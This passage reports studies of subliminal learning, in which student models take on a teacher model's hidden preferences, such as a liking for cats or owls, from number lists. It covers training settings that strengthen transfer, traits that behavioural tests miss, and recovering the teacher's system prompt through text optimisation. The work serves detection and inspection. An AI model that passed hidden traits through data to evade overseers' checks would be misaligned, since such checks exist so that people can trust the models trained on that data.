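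Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that part of this fragility came from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, or step size, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. An inspector therefore can't conclude that a dataset is harmless just because one student trained on it seems normal.

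Testing that student's behaviour can also miss the trait. Vo and colleagues found that their tenth-round students never mentioned owls when the system prompt was empty, even though the students' activations had shifted in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every question.

The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, mapped transfer among sets of 30 colours, cities or animals, using several models and kinds of data. For each teacher, they measured how much the student's probability of giving each possible answer increased relative to its starting value. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 cases, at least one answer from the same group as that trait, such as a similar colour, gained more. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green"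 more than "emerald". Someone who tested the student only for emerald could conclude that little had transferred.

### Reading the lists with the model itself

The most successful search for a readable trace used the model that had written the lists. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started from the fact that, in theory, no other system prompt predicts the data as well as the one that produced it. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so they searched in stages:

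1. They trained a "soft prompt", a set of artificial inputs in place of words, to make the lists as predictable as possible without changing the model.
2. They asked the model to state its system prompt in ordinary language.
3. They built up the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predicted the lists.

The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on data from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. One recovered prompt began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The original model named the target animal 88% of the time on average when given the recovered prompts, compared with 5% under its usual prompt.

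They also showed examples from the data to another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts over many rounds and received a score for each one. It never named the animal in 20 runs. Six other search methods also failed to name it, though some found gibberish strings that predicted the lists better than the usual prompt did.

This method can find an unknown trait because nobody has to suggest an animal first. It also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed the preferences of the students trained on them. But in the number experiments, the researchers knew which model had written the lists and had given each teacher its preference through a system prompt. An inspector with lists from an unknown source would first have to find a model that could detect the trait in them.
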